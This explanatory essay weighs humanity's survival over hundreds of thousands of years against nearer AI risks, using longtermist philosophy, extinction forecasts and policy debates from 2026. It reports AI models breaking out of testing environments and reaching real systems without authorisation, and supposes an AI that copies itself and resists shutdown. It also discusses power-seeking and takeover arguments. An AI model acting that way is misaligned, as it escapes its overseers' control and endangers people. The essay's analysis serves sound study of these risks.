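# Should humanity's survival over the next few hundred thousand years be a policy concern today, compared with nearer AI risks?

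## The question, its terms and the three time spans involved

Long-run survival means humanity continuing to exist for the next few hundred thousand years, about as long as the species has existed so far. Philosophers, economists and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it should be a policy concern today. Some hold that governments should not concern themselves with such a distant period while AI is already doing damage and may soon do more. Longtermists reply that protecting the future is a leading moral priority because nearly everyone who might ever live would live then.

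Long-run survival can be a "policy concern" in a weak or a strong sense. A government already treats it as one if it funds some monitoring of dangerous technology partly because extinction would cut off every later generation, even if it spends a thousand times as much on hospitals. The claim that long-run survival should outrank the nearer dangers of AI is much stronger. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) did a lot to spread the concern, made fairly modest proposals: more vigilance, research into safer technologies, and stronger international institutions. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, Ord suggested that the world spend roughly as much on preventing technological self-destruction as it does on ice cream, up from less than a thousandth of a percent of its output.

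### Three time spans

Present AI harms are the damage that AI is doing now or will do within a few years, such as job loss, fraud, bias and unsafe products. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026), the philosopher Michael LaBossiere gives a longer list that includes theft, violations of privacy and environmental damage, and he blames AI companies for all of these. Such harms affect people alive today, and an investigator can count many of them without forecasting.

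An AI catastrophe is an event within the coming decades in which AI, or people using it, kills billions or permanently takes control from humanity. No such event has happened, so any estimate of its probability is a forecast. Most of the victims would be people alive today or their children.

Long-run survival means survival over hundreds of thousands of years. AI is only one of the things that could affect it, along with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, supervolcanoes and whatever people invent in the next ten thousand years.

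AI catastrophe and human extinction in the long run are separate concerns, though they are easily confused because one event could be both. If AI kills everyone in 2040, for example, that is an AI catastrophe and also the end of long-run survival. But an AI catastrophe that kills three billion people might leave the rest to rebuild and last another 300,000 years. Humanity could also get through this century's AI unharmed and die out in the year 60,000 for an unrelated reason.

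The phrase "near-term AI risk" adds to the confusion, because people use it both for present AI harms and for an AI catastrophe. Two officials could agree that near-term AI risks should come before humanity's distant future, yet one might want rules on biased hiring software while the other wants to stop companies from training their most powerful systems because everyone might be dead in ten years. Writers differ in the same way. LaBossiere suspects that the doomsday scenario is a red herring that draws attention away from "more immediate" harms. In *the basic argument for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the "credible near-term risks" are human disempowerment and extinction. A risk qualifies under that usage if there is even a 1% chance that someone will develop a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive.

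People also conflate the risk of an AI catastrophe with the question of long-run survival. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* (September 2026), a commentator traced much of the public alarm about AI to circles that worry about extinction centuries, millennia or even millions of years ahead. The commentator found the popular versions of their ideas absurd and saw the number of AI pessimists from those circles as a reason to treat the warnings with caution, while granting that none of this makes AI safe. It is reasonable to ask where a warning comes from. But these warnings were about the next few years, and an AI catastrophe could kill people whether or not they accept longtermism.

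The complaint that talk of extinction is a "distraction" can rest on two different objections. The first is that the catastrophe is unlikely. The science writer Philip Ball argues this on the ground that people in the AI industry have mostly predicted badly (Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that AI already does harm and carries real risks, but rejects extinction by 2030 (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). He has never seen anyone explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work) would get from wanting to annihilate the species to doing it. The second objection, raised by the reviewer of *The Precipice*, is that giving the far future its full weight would make people care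 too little about climate change and too much about "notional threats" such as rogue AI. Evidence about AI could settle the first objection but not the second, which is about how much the far future should weigh.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and longtermism

Extinction means that no human beings are left. LaBossiere doubts that AI could cause it, since at least a few people would probably survive whatever AI did. This strict definition also explains why Ord rated the risk from nuclear war lower than many readers would expect. He thought that New Zealand, for example, would probably come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions, and he put the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's prospects in the next century at one in a thousand.

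An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could be worth. Examples of the second kind include a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers and, on most views, an AI takeover that leaves people alive but never again in charge. Even a dreadful century would not count if humanity later recovered. The second kind is harder to identify than extinction because doing so requires a view of what makes a future good.

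| Event | Present AI harm | AI catastrophe | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI system unfairly refuses loans this year | Yes | No | No | No |
| A pandemic made with AI kills three billion people in 2035, and the survivors rebuild | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI takes control for good in 2040 and keeps people alive | No | Yes | No | Yes, unless life under AI turns out well |
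| AI kills everyone in 2040 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A supervolcano kills everyone in the year 60,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes, if much of humanity's potential still lay ahead |

Not everyone uses these terms this way. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk", the common abbreviation of "existential risk", only for extinction by AI. By contrast, in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes a shift in longtermists' focus over the last few years towards AI risks that humanity would survive. She suggests several causes, including that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, looks more promising than it once did. She also thinks some of the causes may be sociological, and is unsure how much the shift should change anyone's mind.

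The philosopher William MacAskill first used the word "longtermism" in 2017, within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Weak longtermism holds that improving the far future is one key moral priority among others. Strong longtermism holds that it is the most important feature of our best options. Suppose a minister can pay either for malaria nets that will save ten thousand children or for a laboratory safety scheme that makes an engineered pandemic slightly less likely. A weak longtermist gives real weight to the later generations whom a pandemic might prevent from existing, but may still choose the nets. A strong longtermist expects the options' effects on the far future to far outweigh their effects in this century, and so to decide which option is best.

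Neither form of longtermism includes any claim about AI. A longtermist who thought AI harmless would worry about pandemics instead. People can also fear an AI catastrophe without being longtermists. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive.

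### Where the concern came from

The atomic bomb made human-caused extinction a practical concern. Ten years after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in a joint manifesto that nuclear weapons might bring "universal death". In 1982 the journalist Jonathan Schell also considered the people who would never be born, writing that humanity would be dying in infancy, when it perhaps had millions of years ahead of it.

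Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, turned this into a problem for moral theory in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three progressively worse outcomes: world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Measured in deaths, the first difference is ninety-nine times larger. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the remaining 1% are the possible ancestors of everyone who might live later, and killing them would end human history.

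Nick Bostrom, another philosopher at Oxford, took up the subject in the early 2000s. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he argued for putting safety before speed because a spacefaring civilisation could support an enormous number of people. Ord, who had studied under Parfit, combined the philosophy with a survey of the dangers in *The Precipice*. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with AI as the largest part.

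In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't mention future generations, and by then people could fear extinction without knowing the philosopher Derek Parfit's arguments about them.

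### The events of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that some of their AI models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, as the Associated Press reported in ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He said some of the people developing AI believed that it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. LaBossiere quotes Coxon, from the BBC, as saying that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future".

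Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time colleagues who were staying supported the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

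On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. One danger he named was a takeover of the entire internet by rogue AI agents, possibly within six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction the same day, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show the call was a bid for regulation in their own favour. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

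Warnings also came from people with less to gain. Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president on 16 September about the existential risk from AI. The public often wonders whether such warnings are hype from the companies. Green (2026) answered in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians could see the speed of development for themselves. This is good evidence on how fast AI is improving at mathematics, but weaker evidence on whether AI will kill anyone, because mathematicians have no special record on that question.

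A week later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than the bill's name suggests. The definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans controlled at the time, in a story Fortune published as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

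The periods in these warnings run from six months to ten years, and ten years is one thirty-thousandth of 300,000 years. An official who ignored everything after 2040 would still have to decide whether Hubinger or Marcus is roughly right. The example of a "notional" threat in the old review of Ord's book is also out of date. Breaking out of a test environment is far less serious than killing everyone, but companies now have to report AI systems acting outside their developers' control.

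### Four questions

Even with the danger this close, concern for long-run survival could strengthen the case for acting or change which actions are best. Whether it does depends on four questions. How long can humanity last? If it is bound to die out within a few centuries anyway, there is no long future to protect. Which problems can wait? Some will be just as easy to solve in fifty years, but others will be impossible to solve by then. How much do future people count, both those who will exist whatever anyone does and those who will exist only if humanity survives? And what can anyone do now that would still make a difference in a hundred thousand years?

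## What surviving for a few hundred thousand years would take

The hazard rate is the chance that an event such as extinction happens in a given year or century, if it has not happened already. If the yearly hazard rate of human extinction is always r, humanity survives one year with probability 1 − r, two years with probability (1 − r)², and T years with probability (1 − r)^T. When r is small, this last probability is almost exactly e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718.

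Small risks add up over 300,000 years. For an even chance of surviving that long, the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years must be about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which means a yearly risk of about 1 in 430,000. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, and its chance of surviving all 3,000 centuries would be about 1 in 10 trillion.

The risk may well change from one century to the next, but the formula still works if we replace rT with the sum of all the yearly rates. One dangerous century therefore does not rule out a long future, but thousands of them would. Anyone who expects humanity to last for hundreds of thousands of years must also expect the average risk over that time to be far below 1% per century.

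### Natural risk

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases threatened people long before modern technology. Adding up estimates of these risks would leave out any hazard that nobody has thought of. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids this problem by starting from the age of the species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and it would probably not have lasted that long if the yearly risk of extinction had been large.

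They calculated how probable that record would be at different rates. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is only about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten. The true rate is probably lower than that too, though it would not be very surprising if humanity had beaten odds of one in ten. The limits become stricter if the record starts earlier:

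| Start of the record | Yearly risk almost certainly below | Yearly risk probably below | Chance of 300,000 more years at the "probably below" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years ago | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 3% |
| Modern humans, 315,000 years ago (an older fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 11% |
| Split from the Neanderthals, 588,000 years ago | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 31% |
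| First members of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 71% |

These rates are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. The limit based on modern humans alone, 1 in 87,000, is about five times the rate that would give an even chance of surviving a few hundred thousand years, so it doesn't settle whether a long future is likely. The record of the whole genus is more encouraging, but using it assumes that people today face no more natural risk than *Homo erectus* did.

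Other species offer a check. The highest fossil-based estimate of mammal extinction rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for bias in the fossil record. At rates like these, humanity would have a better than even chance of surviving natural hazards for another 300,000 years. The hazards themselves also seem either rare or survivable. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years. Supervolcanoes may erupt as often as every 17,000 years, but human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

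Reasoning from survival may be flawed, because only species that survive long enough to develop science have scientists to study their record. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, all scientists would find a record at least that long, even if almost every intelligent species died out sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead treated the arrival of science as a chance event. If an intelligent species typically dies out within 1,000 years but typically needs a million years to develop science, the few that succeed will do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, and their scientists will find a short record. Humanity's long record is therefore still evidence that the risk is low, and in this model accounting for the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two.

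The reasoning breaks down only if science almost never arrives early. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This suggests that the timing was not so fixed. The comparison with other mammals also largely avoids the problem, because whether they died out made little difference to whether human scientists would exist.

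### How people estimate human-made risk

The ceilings do not apply to dangers that earlier humans never faced. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and by the same one-in-ten standard, surviving that long shows only that the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war is probably below about 1 in 35. The record for engineered pandemics and powerful AI is even shorter.

Forecasters therefore tend to break a danger into steps, guess the probability of each step and multiply. In 1962 President Kennedy judged that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. Together, these figures put the extinction risk that year at 1 in 3,000 or more, over four times the paper's most cautious upper limit for natural risk. But this estimate relies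 on a president's impression and a figure chosen only for illustration.

Forecasting extinction from an engineered pandemic requires guessing how many people will be able to make a suitable pathogen, whether any of them will release it, and how far it would spread. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Nobody has data on how likely a pathogen would be to do that.

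In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the same method to AI over the next few thousand years. In their model, humanity survives if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, if people ban such AI, if its goals keep it from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If all four safeguards fail, humanity is destroyed, which in their definition includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working, if the earlier ones have failed, gets a total risk of about 6%. If each has a 10% chance of working, the total risk is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand. A ninefold difference in the estimated chance that each safeguard fails therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in the total risk. The philosophers think that 90% is too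 optimistic and that the risk is at least 5%.

In 2020 Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, including 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from all natural hazards together. These were personal judgements, and he warned that they could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, ranked the dangers differently in a large tournament in 2022. Their median estimates of the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were 4% for nuclear war, about 2% for AI and 0.8% for an engineered pathogen.

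### Surveys and forecasts about AI

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). About half were asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

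Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so worried researchers might have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead author, responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had hardly thought about the effects of superhuman AI gave the same median of 5%. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but people who have hardly thought about a question provide weak evidence about it, and AI Impacts agrees that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

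There are more recent figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from a survey that closed on 10 June. AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They considered a slow scenario, in which AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These were the median answers:

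| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, so the experts' figures for extinction would be lower. But the question leaves out an AI takeover that kills few people.

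Which scenario is closer to the truth depends on timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply a roughly 40% chance that it happens by 2050.

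Everyone in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* who revised their AGI forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, which predicts when AI will automate coding, also shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's as below 0.01%. Differences in period and in what people mean by "doom" explain some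 of the gap, but clearly not all of it.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models and found that the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence because the models probably repeat published human estimates. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources.

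### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The 2026 panel may have made the same mistake. Its median expert expected that the best AI at the end of the year would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The research organisation METR had already measured a little over 3 hours by 8 May.

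If faster progress brings more danger, as the 2026 panel believed, people who underestimate progress may underestimate the danger too. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their views on long-term risks, so the tournament doesn't show that the pessimists are right.

Argument has not settled the matter either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament exchanged their best arguments for four months without materially changing each other's minds. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential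 catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

Lay opinion moves more easily. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled 89 people at an hour-long Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of AI existential risk rose from the 40–60% band to 60–80%, but none of the ten self-described experts in the audience raised theirs.

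So no one should base a policy on the difference between 5% and 10%. But long-run survival requires such a low risk that even the sceptics' figure of 0.12% matters. Spread over the rest of the century, it is a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 60,000, about seven times the rate that would give humanity an even chance of lasting 300,000 years. However, the sceptics' figure also includes existential catastrophes that leave people alive.

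### A challenge to the argument from power-seeking

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges one of the main arguments that AI is an existential risk. According to this argument, an AI with almost any goal would find power useful, would therefore seek it, and could end up permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals, but denies that an agent will therefore pursue it whatever the consequences. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument requires AI systems that care so little about anything else that they would disempower humanity to gain power.

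Defenders reply that training could produce such systems by accident. For example, an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of failure the argument requires. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but much weaker evidence of how a more powerful system would act when pursuing a goal on its own. The incidents of summer 2026, in which models broke out of testing environments, are more relevant to how such a system would act, although they fell far short of an attempt to control humanity.

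Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical version of the argument in 2021. It considers an agent that can either shut down or move to a state with several further options. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards the agent attaches to the possible outcomes, at least as many favour keeping options open as favour shutting down, because shutdown is a single outcome and staying on leads to many. Thorstad objects that counting shuffles reveals little about what a trained agent will want. Most shuffles of a decent person's values would favour harming an old lady, because there are many ways to harm her and only a few ways to help her cross the street, but nobody concludes from this that decent people are decent by luck. The theorem would also imply that most agents would choose to enter a large enough network of harmless states and count sheep there forever.

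These are strong objections to the claim that almost any advanced AI would seek to take over. They don't show that a takeover is unlikely, since a particular training method could still produce an AI with dangerous goals. They also don't reduce the risk of people misusing AI, for example to make a pathogen. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so Thorstad cautiously concludes that doubts about that risk make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

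### The next few decades come first

The chance of surviving 300,000 years is the chance of surviving the coming decades multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest. So it cannot be higher than the chance of surviving the coming decades, however safe later centuries are.

Suppose asteroids, eruptions and natural disease together have a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. A 1% chance of extinction from AI in the coming decades would then lower humanity's odds of long-run survival by the same amount as about 8,700 years of those natural hazards. A 10% chance would match about 92,000 years of them, and even a 0.12% chance would match about 1,000 years.

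Most of the danger over 300,000 years may come from things nobody has invented yet. A century ago, hardly anyone would have named nuclear weapons as a threat to the species, and people today are no better able to list the threats of the year 5000. But governments can't do much about a danger nobody can describe. AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are the largest threats to human survival that anyone can now name, and all three could strike within the lifetimes of people alive today. An official concerned only with the next 300,000 years would therefore start with much the same list of dangers as one worried about the next thirty.

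## Whether long-run survival can wait while present AI harms are dealt with

Governments have limited money and staff, and AI is already harming people. Some critics therefore want to postpone work on humanity's long-run survival. They might argue that later generations can protect the distant future better than people can today, or that present AI harms deserve priority whatever later generations can do. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

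### Urgency and importance

The importance of a problem is how much better things will go if somebody solves it than if nobody ever does. Its urgency is how much worse things will go if people start work on it later instead of now. A parking meter that runs out in five minutes is urgent but hardly important. In roughly a billion years the Sun will make the Earth too hot to live on, which is very important if anyone is still here, but putting off work on the problem for another century would do no harm.

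Urgency depends on how long the work takes as well as on the deadline. If a hazard will strike in 30 years and the defences take 10 years to build, people can wait 20 years before the delay makes them less safe, but only two years if the defences take 28. A problem with no deadline can also be urgent if its damage mounts up every day, as it does with most present AI harms.

When nobody knows the deadline, waiting lowers the chance of being ready in time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast, artificial general intelligence has a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2039 and an even chance by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. If the necessary safeguards take 13 years to develop, starting work at the end of 2026 gives about a three-in-four chance of finishing in time, and starting at the end of 2037 gives about a one-in-two chance. Each year of delay lowers the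 chance by around two percentage points, even though the median date is more than twenty years away.

Waiting can also help, because tools get cheaper and people learn which dangers are real. Anyone who tried to protect humanity from superintelligence in 1900 would have wasted the effort.

### The argument for leaving survival to later generations

The best case for deferral has three premises:

1. Most of the danger to long-run survival lies far in the future.
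2. Later people will be richer and better informed, so they will be better able to deal with it.
3. Little that anyone does now would help them.

The conclusion is that people today should leave long-run survival to later generations and spend their money on the problems of their own time.

Each premise has some support. There are 3,000 centuries in 300,000 years, so if the risk were small and the same in every century, this century would account for about a three-thousandth of the total. If incomes grow by 1% a year, people will be about 145 times richer in five centuries. Distant generations are also hard to help now. A government that set up a fund in 1726 to save the people of 2026 from extinction might have prepared for comets and plague, but it could not have prepared for nuclear weapons or AI, and war or embezzlement would probably have emptied the fund long ago.

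Accepting this argument doesn't require caring less about future people. Someone who thinks a death in the year 60,000 is exactly as bad as a death today can still believe that people closer to that date should be the ones to prevent it. But the argument has an unstated premise that later people will exist and still be able to do so.

### An asteroid in 50,000 years and a technology in ten

Suppose astronomers knew that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 50,000 years and kill everyone. (Real orbit forecasts don't reach nearly that far.) Later generations would be much better placed to deal with it, since spaceflight is less than a century old and NASA first changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, by crashing a spacecraft into it.

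It is less obvious that present effort would not help, because an asteroid pushed earlier has longer to drift off course and so needs a gentler push. But waiting 500 years would use up only 1% of the available time and make the necessary push only about 1% stronger. Five centuries of technological progress would surely more than make up for that. The only job worth doing now is to record the finding so that nobody loses it.

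The premises that justify waiting become false as the asteroid's arrival approaches, so not every generation could use them to defer the work. People living fifty years before the impact could not say that most of the danger was far away, and would have no reason to expect their grandchildren to have time to act. A generation could still wait too long if it underestimated how long the work would take, so it is safer to start somewhat early.

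Suppose that in ten years a company will release a technology that nobody can recall and that has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. It might be an AI system that copies itself across the world's computers and resists attempts to shut it down. Even if most of the danger over the next 300,000 years came later, from other sources, that would be no reason to ignore this technology, because people born after the release could not prevent it.

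Future gains in wealth and knowledge are also a weak reason to wait. At 2% growth, people in ten years will be about 22% richer, and they will know more about AI. That may be a reason to leave some of the technical work until year seven or eight, but after the release, the extra money and knowledge would come too late to prevent it. If any safeguard would work, work done now can also help a lot, because a safeguard in place on the day of release would protect everyone who lived afterwards.

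The argument for deferral has to be judged separately for each hazard. An official can leave a far-future asteroid impact to people in the year 3000 and still treat powerful AI as a problem for this year. Governments spend almost nothing on preventing extinction in the year 50,000, so deferring that work would free very little money to help victims of fraud or biased software.

Many people who fear AI expect the technology they fear to arrive in ten years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The institute would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. If it is right about both, the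 people who must deal with the danger are already adults and cannot leave it to a later generation.

A good reply to the argument for deferral is that leaving the risk of an AI catastrophe to a later generation would amount to doing nothing about it. But this reply depends on forecasts of early superintelligence that many people reject. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2200 can accept the reasoning and still wait. The reply also doesn't show that preventing an AI catastrophe should get more money than addressing present AI harms.

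### How often people give distance in time as their reason

Few people in the public debate about AI seem to make the argument for deferral. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used three AI models to extract the reasoning about AI from 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show. A revised version covers 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Only two speakers on the optimistic side argued that the danger may be centuries away, that acting now would probably not change the outcome and that future people will be better placed to act.

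Other arguments were more common among the optimists. Ten speakers said there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and five said other catastrophic threats, such as nuclear war or climate change, were more pressing. Four said fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out more concrete concerns. Among the pessimists, six blamed complacency or denial for delaying work on safety, and three argued that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

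The ten speakers who saw no near-term path to superintelligence thought that a catastrophe was not imminent or credible. Their view also concerned time, but they were not defending deferral, the general principle that later people should handle later dangers. A speaker who became convinced that superintelligence was five years away would lose the reason for being calm, but such news would not affect the principle.

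Truong and colleagues also paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and looked for the earliest point at which the reasoning conflicted. About 40% of these conflicts were over cause and effect, 26% over forecasts and 11% over values. The first version of the analysis put the share for values at about 1%, so that figure depends heavily on the method. On either figure, the speakers mostly disagreed about what AI will do. But they were podcast guests, who don't set budgets and may not be typical. Academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of the guests who discussed AI risk, and about 88% of those guests were men.

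### The case for putting present AI harms first

Critics can also put present AI harms first without making any claim about later generations. These harms are certain, affect identifiable people, and can be fixed now.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made an early version of this case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the same day in May 2023 as the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They accepted that a future AI system might go rogue and wipe out humanity, but thought that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories of the statement believed that runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. Meanwhile, AI was already causing harm, and they expected it to increase inequality and help power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies undermine freedom.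 They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of dealing with existing AI.

Their argument about timing is now harder to make. In 2023 they wrote that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry's leaders should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Anyone who now shares that estimate can't use the 2023 argument to put present harms first, because by the same reasoning they should support drastic action against extinction.

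Lazar and colleagues also predicted that people using AI recklessly or maliciously would become dangerous well before AI became dangerous on its own. That part of their case has held up better, and Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is likewise more concerned about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another. But misuse could also cause an AI catastrophe, for example if someone used AI to make a pathogen. So this is an argument for working on misuse first, and it doesn't show that all catastrophic risks can wait.

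The certainty of present harms is a good reason to act on them, since money spent on a danger that never appears may be wasted. But governments also spend money to prevent uncertain harms, such as when they build flood defences against storms that have a 1% chance of happening in any given year. And even when a harm is certain, a remedy may not work. Everyone may agree that a company's hiring software is biased, but a law against such bias could still fail because regulators can't see how the software makes decisions.

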